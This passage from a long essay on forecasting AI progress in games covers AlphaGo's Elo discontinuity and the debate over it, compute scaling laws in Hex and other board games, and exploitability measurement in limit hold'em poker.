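Going from one GPU to two added 557 Elo points, but going from four to eight added only 40. From 8 GPUs to 176, the average gain was about 56 points per doubling, close to the 60 that MoGo gained at its largest searches. These figures come from games between copies of AlphaGo, so the gains against other opponents were probably smaller.

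DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed, on the same hardware. With neither network, its rating was 1457, well below Crazy Stone's. It was 2416 with the policy network and simulated games, and 2177 with both networks but no simulated games. The policy network alone, playing its most probable move without any search, reached 1517.

### The jump in years

The trend before AlphaGo depends on the years chosen, because Go programs improved quickly until 2012 and then nearly stopped improving. Each jump below is again the observed value minus the predicted value, divided by the yearly rate of improvement before AlphaGo.

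**KGS grade.** Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, or 1.33 grades a year. Extending that line gives 9 dan in 2015. KGS has no grade above 9 dan, so even a perfect player would have shown no jump. A line from 2009 to 2015, when the best programs were at 6 dan, rises by 0.83 grades a year. Placing AlphaGo at 9 dan then gives a jump of

(9 − 6) / 0.83 = 3.6 years

Silver and colleagues count about 230 Elo points to a KGS grade, so the 1,211 points between Crazy Stone and the larger AlphaGo equal 5.3 grades. Without the limit on grades, AlphaGo would have been 11.3 dan, and the jump would equal 6.3 years of progress.

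The trend in handicap stones from 2009 to 2012 predicted an even game in autumn 2015, so AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol came about five months late. The trend from 2009 to June 2015 predicted an even game in late 2022, which makes the win 6.7 years early. If the 4–1 score is worth an extra stone, AlphaGo was about half a year early by the first trend and nine years early by the second.

**Elo.** In DeepMind's tournament, Pachi at 2 dan and Crazy Stone at 6 dan were 631 points apart, which makes a grade worth about 158 points among programs, much less than 230. At that value, programs gained 211 points a year from 2009 to 2012. Continuing at the same rate gives 2403 in 2015, and the jump is

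(3140 − 2403) / 211 = 3.5 years

The table gives the jump in years for each scale and trend. The grade and Elo figures are for AlphaGo Fan in 2015, and the stone figures are for the Lee Sedol match, counted as an even game.

| Scale | Trend from 2009 to 2012 | Trend from 2009 to 2015 | Trend from 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGS grade, with a maximum of 9 dan | 0 | 3.6 | 9 |
| KGS grade, continued above 9 dan | 1.7 | 6.3 | 16 |
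| Handicap stones | −0.4 | 6.7 | no value |
| Elo | 3.5 | 9.2 | 23 |

The results range from slightly behind the trend to 23 years ahead of it. There was no progress in handicap stones between 2012 and 2015, so the formula would divide by zero. The same happens with KGS grades if the trend starts with the fast version of Zen, which was already 6 dan in March 2012.

The size of the jump depends more on the choice of years than on the choice of scale, because including a standstill both lowers the predicted value and reduces the yearly rate by which we divide the gap. AI Impacts does not count a standstill followed by a catch-up as a jump. If the years from 2012 to 2015 were a temporary pause, AlphaGo mostly caught up with the old trend, but if progress had slowed permanently, AlphaGo was many years ahead of the new trend. In early 2015 nobody could have known which was true.

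A longer trend in Elo ratings can be calculated without converting grades. GNU Go won the full-board event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, according to the University of Alberta, and Crazy Stone was the best rival program in 2015. Their ratings in DeepMind's tournament differ by 1,498 points, or 166 a year, although the GNU Go version there was slightly newer than the 2006 winner. AlphaGo Fan was 7 years ahead of this trend, AlphaGo Lee 10, Master 16 and Zero 18, though self-play may have inflated the last two figures considerably. AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump is more than 10 years, so a small change in AlphaGo Lee's rating or in the trend would determine whether it qualifies.

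### The server that closed before the jump

Go programmers had their own rating list, the Computer Go Server (CGOS), where programs play each other automatically. In 2020 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who had forecast in 2011 that programs would overtake people in 2015, plotted the server's highest rating over time. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes slow progress after Monte Carlo methods arrived in 2006, then a large jump on the full board in 2016, with deep learning. Yamashita saw little improvement on the 9-by-9 board.

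The CGOS server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so the graph has no points for the years just before the jump. Any gains during those years would have appeared all at once when it reopened, as the hardware gains on the Swedish chess list did in 2008. There was probably little hidden progress, because KGS grades and handicap games also show a standstill. But a forecaster who relied on CGOS would have had only a slow trend that ended in 2012. The time limit on the full board also changed when the server reopened, from 20 minutes to 15.

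The small board had less room for improvement, since a program had already beaten a 9 dan professional on it without a handicap in 2009. The second player's compensation on the 9-by-9 board also changed after the reopening, from 7.5 points, which makes draws impossible, to 7, which allows them. Draws compress ratings, as they do in chess, so the flat ratings may partly reflect the new rule. Someone who followed only the 9-by-9 ratings would have missed the largest advance in computer Go.

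### What gave warning

In December 2014, ten months before the Fan Hui match, two groups published networks that predicted expert moves. Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reported accuracies of 41.1% and 44.4% on two collections of games. Earlier predictors had reached 30% to 41% and generally played badly without search. The new network, which simply played the move it rated most probable, won 86% of its games against GNU Go and 12% against Fuego, a Monte Carlo program.

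Maddison, Huang and colleagues, half of them at DeepMind, trained a larger network of 12 layers that correctly predicted 55% of expert moves (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014). Without search, it beat GNU Go in 97% of games. It won 46% of games against MoGo at 100,000 simulations a move and 47% against Pachi at 10,000, but only 11% against Pachi at 100,000.

The group also trained smaller networks, which show how playing strength grew with accuracy.

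| Network | Moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Elo relative to GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% | +84 |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% | +293 |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% | +501 |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% | +616 |

A rise of less than 18 percentage points in prediction accuracy brought almost 1,200 Elo points, and both groups expected larger networks to do better still. This was the clearest public sign of the coming jump, but accuracy was difficult to forecast from. Clark and Storkey's network predicted fewer moves than the second one in the table, yet did much better against GNU Go. They had deliberately withheld the previous moves from it, which help to predict a person's next move but may not help to choose a good one. Aja Huang, a DeepMind co-author and 6 dan amateur,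 predicted about 52% of the moves. DeepMind's network matched him at prediction but played far below 6 dan.

Maddison and colleagues also combined the network with tree search. With 100,000 simulations a move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games, a gain of about 326 points. The network alone was about 363 points weaker than Pachi running 100,000 simulations a move. If these differences simply add, the combined program was about as strong as Pachi, which was ranked 2 dan. Zen and Crazy Stone were at 6 dan, so a forecaster who plotted only the best program each year would have omitted it. By late 2015, DeepMind's improved policy network was winning 85% of its games against Pachi without search.

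Two other programs also improved quickly around the turn of 2016. Brundage described how darkforest, a neural-network program built by one or two researchers at Facebook, had climbed two or three grades in a few months to a solid 5 dan on KGS. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Darkforest's climb was a warning because it was so fast, since other programs had passed 5 dan years earlier. Zen19X's grade was unremarkable by itself, because extrapolating the trend from 2009 to 2015 already gave almost 7 dan for the start of 2016.

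After DeepMind's announcement, the published ratings still favored Lee Sedol. AlphaGo was rated 3140 and Lee 3518, which implied that AlphaGo had a 10% chance in each game and less than a 1% chance of winning the match. But AlphaGo's rating was for its October 2015 version, and the program gained about 600 points in the following five months. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, made a more cautious forecast. He told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan Hui, but that he couldn't confidently predict human supremacy would last much longer.

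### The dispute over the break in trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks AI abilities may rise abruptly, saw the Fan Hui match as a break of at least a decade from the trend, and as a sign that fairly simple learning methods could reproduce important parts of human intelligence. The decade figure came from Silver and colleagues, who had written that people believed the feat was at least that far away. They were reporting opinions and had not fitted a trend. They cited two works from 2000 and 2002, before Monte Carlo tree search existed, and the 2014 *Wired* article with Rémi Coulom's guess of ten years. In the table of jumps above, AlphaGo is a decade or more ahead only when measured against the trend from 2012 to 2015.

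Yudkowsky also made an argument that doesn't depend on the exact number of years, which Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reproduces. He grants that nearly all of AlphaGo's technical ingredients already existed, but argues that a program with 19 of 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability of a program with all 20. Small technical steps can therefore lead to a large jump in playing strength. DeepMind's tests support this for the networks. Without them, the program was weaker than Crazy Stone, and adding both networks raised its rating by 1,433 points on the same machine.

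Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than it looked. It had far more hardware than any earlier Go program, a large set of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, while most rivals came from one or a few programmers. He thought it misleading to compare AlphaGo on 176 GPUs with Crazy Stone on one machine, because the best result on a small budget and the best on a huge one are separate records. A fair forecast would have allowed for someone spending much more.

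The hardware tests partly support his view. Reducing AlphaGo from 176 GPUs to one would have cut its lead over Crazy Stone by about 960 points, from 1,211 to about 250. But removing the networks would have cut the lead even more. Together the two reductions exceed the whole lead, so they can't be treated as separate shares of it. AlphaGo needed the GPUs mainly to run the networks, and without the networks the GPUs would have been of little use.

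Training also took the equivalent of one GPU running for about four years, not counting the time needed to generate the value network's training games. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the first policy network, one more day to improve it and a week to train the value network. A hobbyist could hardly have afforded to do this once, let alone repeat it after each failed experiment.

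AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11 without having learned from any human games, so human games were not essential to the method. It played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. But the final version of Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, so DeepMind had replaced human data with computing power.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI progress to be more gradual than Yudkowsky does. He and others who agree with him stress how little anyone had invested in computer Go before DeepMind. In a neglected field, one well-funded group can pass everyone at once. If strong Go programs had been worth a lot of money, companies would have built them earlier and progress would have come in smaller steps. On this view, AlphaGo is weak evidence about commercially valuable AI, where many companies already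 compete.

Other programs give some idea of what would have happened without DeepMind's money. In July 2016, Zen beat a 9 dan professional, Cho Hye-yeon, with a two-stone handicap, according to computer-go.info. That put it about three years ahead of the handicap trend from 2009 to 2015. The comparison is rough, because it rests on one game and Zen's developers could by then read DeepMind's paper. It still suggests that neural networks built with modest resources would have raised playing strength noticeably, but much less than AlphaGo did.

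Another question raised on Issawiki is whether there was a jump inside DeepMind, or whether the company's earlier attempts had improved step by step. The published ratings allow a partial answer. From AlphaGo Fan to Master, the rating rose by about 1,370 points a year, eight times the rate of the previous decade. AlphaGo Lee's rating is within 25 points of a straight line between the two. This is weak evidence, because there are so few versions and self-play biases the ratings, but it looks more like fast, steady progress than a single leap. The rate of improvement changed abruptly at about the time DeepMind began to invest in Go.

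In a 2025 online exchange, one participant cited AlphaGo as an example of programs going almost instantly from useless training partners to unbeatable ones. Another objected that Zen had been stronger than the vast majority of hobby players since 2011 and that by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing to become professionals. The objector also thought Lee Sedol would have beaten the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, since he won a game even against the stronger March 2016 version. A third participant quoted a popular summary that said programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating a champion in six months. The objector agreed that the summary was accurate but thought it made the progress look more sudden than it was by leaving out the years at strong amateur level.

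### Times to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best human. In chess it took about 49 years, from a program rated around 800 in 1957 to Rybka in 2006. In Go it took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

AI Impacts chose 2017 for Go even though a match win doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. A later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. On the Elo model, the later version would win at least half its games against Ke Jie if the earlier one would have won at least 11%.

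These long periods can still end with a sudden jump. Chess programs reached master level, 2200 on the American scale, in 1983 and first beat the champion in a match 14 years later. Go programs were at 5 or 6 dan on KGS in 2012 and beat Lee Sedol only four years later, with most of the gain in the last 15 months. In 2012, someone who expected Go programs to take the same 14 years would have predicted 2026. The 30-year total does not contradict that forecast, because it does not show how the progress was spread over the years.

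## Hex: the whole curve from random to perfect play

The chess and Go records cover only part of the range of possible skill. No one knows how strong perfect play would be in either game, and methods improved as hardware got faster. On small Hex boards, researchers can train programs from random moves to perfect play without changing the method, and so measure how strength changes with compute over the whole range.

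### The game and the experiment

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. *Neurohex* (2016) notes that draws are impossible and that the first player has a winning strategy on every board size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow it, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. Computers have solved every opening move on the 9-by-9 board, so researchers can compare a program with perfect play there.

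Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, used this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained agents on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 using AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network guides a tree search and learns only from self-play. Agents trained on the same board size then played each other for Elo ratings, with perfect play set at zero. For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating any agent reached.

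### The fitted curve

On every board, the curve has a flat start, a straight slope and a ceiling. Below a certain amount of compute, agents play no better than random. Above it, they gain about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reach perfect play and stop improving. For a board of size n and a training run of C arithmetic operations, the slope is

rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4400

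The rating can't rise above zero or fall below that of random play, which is 570 − 270 × n. The table gives the resulting values for four of the boards.

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at which improvement starts (trillion operations) | Compute for perfect play (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | −240 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 5 by 5 | −780 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 7 by 7 | −1320 | 0.9 | 340 |
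| 9 by 9 | −1860 | 4 | 16,000 |

Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The threshold for any improvement also rises, but by how much is uncertain. Jones describes a fourfold rise per step, with the gap between random and perfect play growing by 500 Elo, while the fitted coefficients give a twofold rise and 270 Elo. The coefficients are at least consistent with each other. If the compute for perfect play rises sevenfold and the threshold twofold, the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 3.4, which adds 270 Elo at the fitted rate. With a fourfold rise in the threshold, the gap would grow by only about 120 Elo.

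In chess, draws limit how far a perfect player's rating can rise above the others. Hex has no draws, but the perfect player's rating is still limited, because a perfect player who moves second loses to an opponent who makes no mistakes. If an agent moves first in half its games against a perfect player and wins one in ten of those, it scores 5% overall, so the perfect player can be rated only about 510 points higher.

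Jones also offered a simple model of the slope, in which each agent draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the agent with the highest number wins. An agent that draws twice as many numbers as its opponent holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the general version for a program that tries a problem many times independently and keeps its best attempt. The best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with strengths n and m. Ten times as many attempts are worth exactly 400 Elo, whatever the problem. Hex agents gained somewhat more from training than this simple model implies.

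### What a forecaster would see from each part

The next table shows the fitted curve for the 9-by-9 board. The last column gives the expected score against a perfect player at each rating.

| Training compute (trillion operations) | Rating | Score against perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1860 | 0.002% |
| 10 | −1640 | 0.008% |
| 100 | −1130 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | −620 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | −110 | 35% |
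| 100,000 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose the compute available for training grows tenfold every two years. Agents would then go from random to perfect play in a little over seven years, starting about a year after training compute reaches one trillion operations. A forecaster whose data stop at one trillion operations would have seen no progress despite years of growing compute, and would predict from a straight line through the results that agents will never improve. The jump can't be expressed as years of progress at the earlier rate, because that rate was zero.

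A forecaster with data only from 10 to 1,000 trillion operations sees the rating rise by a steady 510 points with each tenfold increase in operations. Extending that line gives the right date for perfect play if the forecaster knows the rating of perfect play. A forecaster who doesn't know it would follow the line to a rating of +400 at 100,000 trillion operations, which no player can reach. The line also gives a rating 290 points below random play when extended back to one trillion operations.

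Someone who started measuring at 10,000 trillion operations would see a gain of 110 points and then no further gain. They could correctly conclude that more compute no longer helps on this board, but not that the method has reached its limit, because the same formula gives a gain of 510 points on the 11-by-11 board between 10,000 and 100,000 trillion operations. From ratings alone, a program that has nearly solved its game looks the same as one whose method has stopped improving. Researchers can use a solver to tell the two apart in Hex, but nobody has a perfect chess player for the same check.

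### The same gains as scores and as ratings

The score column would have misled a forecaster for longer than the rating column. Between 10 and 1,000 trillion operations, agents gained more than 1,000 Elo, while their score against perfect play stayed below 3%. The score then rose by 32 percentage points with the next tenfold increase in operations.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines how this choice of measure affects comparisons between rich and poor developers. It compares two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a win rate, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero because both approach the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

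An Elo rating on a straight slope grows faster than that. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 240 Elo, and one developer's compute grows tenfold every year while another's takes two years. The gap between their programs then widens by 120 points a year, but both programs' scores against a human champion approach 100%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A developer still needs the best engine to win engine tournaments, but not to beat people. On a small Hex board, the Elo gap eventually closes too, because ratings can't rise beyond perfect play.

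### Predicting large boards from small ones

Because the curve changes regularly from one board size to the next, Jones could fit it to small boards only and forecast results on larger ones. The forecast error fell roughly exponentially as Jones added more small boards. Perfect play on the 9-by-9 board takes over 2,000 times as much compute as on the 5-by-5 board, so a forecaster could learn a lot about a large experiment from much smaller ones. This is the strongest case for compute curves as an early warning, because someone who trained agents only up to 5 by 5 could have predicted both the long flat start on 9 by 9 and the climb that follows.

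Small errors in the growth factor compound with each board size. If the true factor per board size were eight instead of seven, a forecast four sizes ahead would underestimate the required compute by a factor of 1.7, equivalent to about 120 Elo. A forecast ten sizes ahead would be off by a factor of 3.8. Jones tested only one game and one training method, on boards no larger than 9 by 9. The rule gives about 40 million trillion operations for perfect play on the 13-by-13 board used in tournaments, but no one can confirm this without a solver for that board.

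An agent can also use more compute while playing. Jones found that agents with ten times as much training needed only about one fifteenth as much search during a game to reach the same strength. A forecaster who tracks only training compute, or only the hardware used in matches, could therefore miss that one can substitute for the other.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested a similar forecast further beyond the data. They trained agents at Google DeepMind on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get Elo ratings, they had pairs of agents play the same 1,024 generated levels and counted the agent with more reward on each level as the winner. They fitted a line to ratings over a hundredfold range of compute, then extended it.

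| Game | Elo per tenfold increase | Error at 10 times the compute | Error at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 241 | 41 too high | 80 too high |
| Craftax | 224 | 45 too low | 81 too high |

An 80-point error is equivalent to the effect of slightly more than doubling compute, which is quite good for a hundredfold extrapolation. Both of the longer forecasts were too high, though, so the slope may have started to flatten. Predictability also depended on the choice of scale. Lines through the agents' average reward predicted much worse, and in Craftax such a line didn't even fit the data it was based on.

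The overall trend in Craftax also hid a reversal. A larger network was ahead of a smaller one at the lowest budget, behind it at three times that budget and ahead again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because agents stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter a dungeon for more reward, which freed network capacity for reuse and temporarily removed the larger network's advantage. A forecaster with only two small experiments in that range might have concluded that larger networks were worse.

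### Connect Four, Pentago and where the curve breaks

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated the AlphaZero experiment with Connect Four and Pentago. Connect Four players drop pieces into columns to make a line of four, while Pentago players try to make a line of five and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. The researchers trained each configuration six times and calculated ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

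In Connect Four and Pentago, Elo again rose in a straight line, by 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until agents approached perfect play. In Bradley-Terry terms, strength was proportional to compute raised to the power 0.55 in both games, compared with about 1.3 in Hex. An agent with twice the compute of its opponent would therefore win about 59% of games in Connect Four or Pentago, and 71% in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the results differ so much. The cause could be the games themselves, or that they changed only the width of their networks, while Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider. In either case, a forecaster can't assume that the slope from one game holds for another.

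The straight line might have come from agents sharing the same habits, so they rated the Connect Four agents again, using only games against weakened versions of a perfect solver. The slope was almost identical. But a network's error in judging positions, measured against the solver, predicted its playing strength poorly. Clark and Storkey's Go network had shown a similar mismatch between predicting moves and winning games.

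The two scaling rules also imply a best network size for each amount of compute. The networks in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far smaller than that. If the rules applied to Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute by making the networks up to a hundred times larger. The rules may not apply, since Go and chess are much bigger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. Smaller networks also choose moves faster, which helps in a timed match. Still, a forecast that assumes compute is used most efficiently may not describe what a real project will do.

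Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on two other games, checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. In both games, Elo rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the first agents had not hit a rating ceiling.

Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to how often each position occurs in training. Players of Oware and checkers remove pieces until few are left on the board, so many games end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks got better at judging these late positions and worse at judging early ones, which matter more. During training, the largest network first learned the early positions and then partly forgot them. The evidence is weaker for checkers, where late positions are harder to separate from the rest. Neumann and Gros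 note that chess and Go games don't converge on a few endings, so they needn't have the same problem. But someone who had tested only small Oware networks would have had no warning of the decline.

### Experimental curves and historical ones

Experiments like these change the amount of compute but keep the training method the same. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) instead used historical records. They plotted the ratings of 31 chess programs and 104 Go results against the power of the computers that played the games, and fitted a straight line to each set. A tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 Elo in chess and 246 in Go.

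The two slopes are very similar, but they measure something different from the Hex slope. They count only the hardware used during play, not the compute used to train programs like AlphaGo. The Go ratings are also indirect, because Thompson and colleagues derived them from handicap stones and grades using the European federation's conversion, which was itself uncertain.

More importantly, the lines have no separate term for time, so their slopes include the effect of any improvement in methods that happened as compute grew. Chess programs' compute grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. If hardware alone added 121 Elo per tenfold increase and better methods added 17 a year, the methods would add roughly another 121 over seven years. A line fitted to compute alone would then have the observed slope of 242, but a team that bought ten times as many processors overnight would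 gain only 121. This even split between hardware and methods matches Grace's rough estimate for chess.

Thompson and colleagues argue that engineers' experiments prove that more compute causes better performance. This is a good reason to believe that hardware caused some of the gain, but it doesn't show that hardware caused all 242 points. Compute explains 88% of the variation in their chess ratings, but the fit could be just as good if better methods caused part of the gain, since compute and methods both improved steadily over the same decades.

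Skill and compute grew together less neatly in Go than in chess, and compute explains only 49% of the variation in skill. The typical error of the fitted line is 396 Elo, equivalent to a factor of about 40 in compute, compared with 180 Elo and a factor of between five and six in chess. Zen's results help explain the larger error, because it outplayed MoGo with less than a hundredth as many processor cores, which a line based on hardware alone cannot account for.

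An experimental curve estimates how much a bigger budget will improve an existing method, but it gives no information about methods that nobody has invented yet, which was the main weakness of Hearn's forecast for Go. A historical curve includes the effects of past inventions, so it can forecast well if new ones keep coming at the same rate.

### How many levels of skill a game has

The Hex experiment also shows that the gap in skill between the worst and best players is wider on larger boards. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) compares this gap across games by counting skill levels. The count is the length of the longest possible line of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% score corresponds to about 70 Elo.

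| Game | Skill levels, at least |
|---|---|
| Go, 19 by 19 | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
| Go, 9 by 9 | 14 |
| Chinese chess | 14 |
| Shogi | 11 |
| Checkers | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
| Poker | 1 |

By the same measure, the fitted Hex curve has about 4 levels between random and perfect play on the 3-by-3 board and 27 on the 9-by-9 board. The count of 27 doesn't show that 9-by-9 Hex is deeper than chess, because the Hex count starts from random moves and the chess count from human beginners.

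The counts depend heavily on which players are included. Cauwet and colleagues show that bad players could create an enormous number of levels in Go by encoding a number in their first stones and resigning to any opponent with a lower number. The Go estimate comes partly from a mailing-list calculation that found 13 classes of human players, each beating the class below it 75% of the time. A 75% step is about 2.7 times as wide as a 60% step, so the 13 classes correspond to 35 levels. Other ratings raised the total to 40.

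They also found that the Elo model fits large differences in strength poorly. The rating gaps between neighbouring players added up to a different total from the gap measured by matching the strongest directly against the weakest. The same problem could affect the 1,860-point gap between random and perfect Hex play, since agents that far apart almost never produce the upsets needed to test it.

A game with few skill levels isn't necessarily easy for a program. Luck decides many games of backgammon and poker, so even a much better player may win less than 60% of the time.

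## Limit poker: measuring the distance from perfect play

Researchers have measured how far programs are from perfect play in two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. They needed such a measure because poker results are very noisy and sometimes can't be used to rank the players at all. No one can make the same measurement for chess or Go on the full board.

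### The game and its luck

In limit hold'em, each player gets two private cards. The dealer then reveals five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold and give up the money bet so far, match the opponent's bet, or raise it. "Limit" means the rules fix the size of raises and cap their number. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best hand from their private cards and the shared cards wins.

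In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) count about 3.2 × 10^17 possible states in the game, fewer than in checkers. Poker is still much harder for programs, because a player can't see the opponent's cards and has to act the same way in every state that looks the same. A player who bet only with good cards would reveal them by betting, so a good strategy includes random bluffs. A complete strategy is a huge table of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of raising with a certain hand after a certain series of bets.

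The winnings from one hand have a standard deviation of about 5,000 milli-big-blinds (mbb), while professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb a hand from weaker players. It takes about 27,000 hands to distinguish an average win of 50 mbb from zero at 95% confidence.

### Cycles

Playing more hands reduces the noise, but it can't produce a ranking where none exists. Suppose player A calls almost every bet, B bluffs constantly and C bets only with strong cards. A beats B by catching bluffs, B beats C by scaring C into folding too often, and C beats A by winning large pots, each in 70% of their matches.

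Under the Elo formula, a 70% score corresponds to a lead of 147 points. A should therefore be rated 147 points above B and 294 above C, and should beat C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 30% of the time. Elo's best fit gives all three players the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, a 2018 paper on rating systems, shows that Elo fits if and only if the leads, converted to rating points, add up to zero around every loop of players. Here they add up to about 442.

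The ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. If two copies of C join and everyone plays everyone equally often, B usually beats three opponents and A usually loses to three. Elo then puts B about 113 points above A and predicts that B will win 66% of their matches, although A still wins 70%. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns about such copies, and lists of game programs often contain many versions of the same program. It also gives an example in which Elo fails without a cycle. A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, so Elo would predict that A beats C 57% of the time, but A actually wins 90%.

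### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability, a strategy's average loss to the opponent who plays best against it, doesn't depend on the pool of players. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of one unit per round, a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses the most to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins 50% of the rounds and loses 25%, gaining an average of 0.25 units per round, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Exploitability is 1 for a player who always chooses rock and 0 for one who chooses each option a third of the time.

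In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone, including someone who always plays rock. A match between these two would end roughly level however long it lasted, even though one plays perfectly and the other is as exploitable as possible. In hold'em, researchers average exploitability over both seats because the dealer has an advantage.

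### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Since 2007 most of the best limit programs have used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from the University of Alberta for approaching perfect play. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the strategy the program actually used. The method works as follows:

1. The program starts with equal probabilities for all actions at every decision point.
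2. It plays against a copy of itself and works out what each action would earn on average. To do this at a given decision point, it assumes that it had deliberately played to get there, and weights the result by how likely the cards and the opponent were to allow it. This assumption is the "counterfactual" part.
3. It compares each action's earnings with those of its current strategy and adds the difference to that action's total regret.
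4. It sets new probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets and returns to step 2.
5. After many rounds, it averages the strategies from all of them.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors one copy always plays rock and the other always plays paper. The first copy loses one unit. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2. In the next round, the first copy therefore plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds, and the second copy adjusts in turn. The two strategies may keep changing in response to each other, but their averages approach one third for each option. In general, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, this brings the averaged strategies closer to perfect play.

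Limit hold'em has about 14 trillion decision points even after equivalent ones are merged, far too many for the computers of 2007 to solve. Programmers therefore grouped similar hands, solved the smaller game and used the solution in the real one. A strategy that was nearly perfect in the simplified game could still have large weaknesses in real poker, and for several years no one could measure how large they were.

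### Exact figures for competition programs

Checking every state of limit hold'em one at a time would take about ten years at three billion states a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) made this much faster by evaluating all the possible private hands together for each sequence of bets and shared cards, which both players can see. They also treated suits as interchangeable where this made no difference. The calculation for one program then took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

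The table shows their results for seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program in the main event.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 |
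| Littlerock | 422 | −77 |

Folding every hand has an exploitability of 750 mbb a hand, and even the worst of these programs was much less exploitable. Always calling (1,163) and always raising (3,698) are much worse than folding. But the best program could still lose 135 mbb a hand, more than 2.5 times what a professional hopes to win.

The competition winner ranked only fourth by exploitability. PULPO ranked sixth but won a separate event for the highest total winnings, because its programmers designed it to win more from weak opponents. It also lost far less to Rockhopper than GS6.IRO did, although GS6.IRO was less exploitable. In matches against Rockhopper, five of the programs were within ten mbb of each other or level with it, while their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399.

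Johanson and colleagues also tracked two strategies during training. Exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, because the strategies were adapting too closely to the simplification. Anyone who measured progress in the simplified game would have seen steady improvement even while the strategies were becoming easier to exploit in the real one.

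### Polaris against the professionals

By then a program had beaten professionals. In July 2007, the University of Alberta's Polaris played four matches of 500 hands against Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, who each faced a separate copy. Both games used the same cards with the seats reversed, so Laak held the cards that Polaris held against Eslami. Polaris won one match, lost two and tied one. In 2008 an improved version won three matches, lost two and tied one against a team of limit hold'em specialists.

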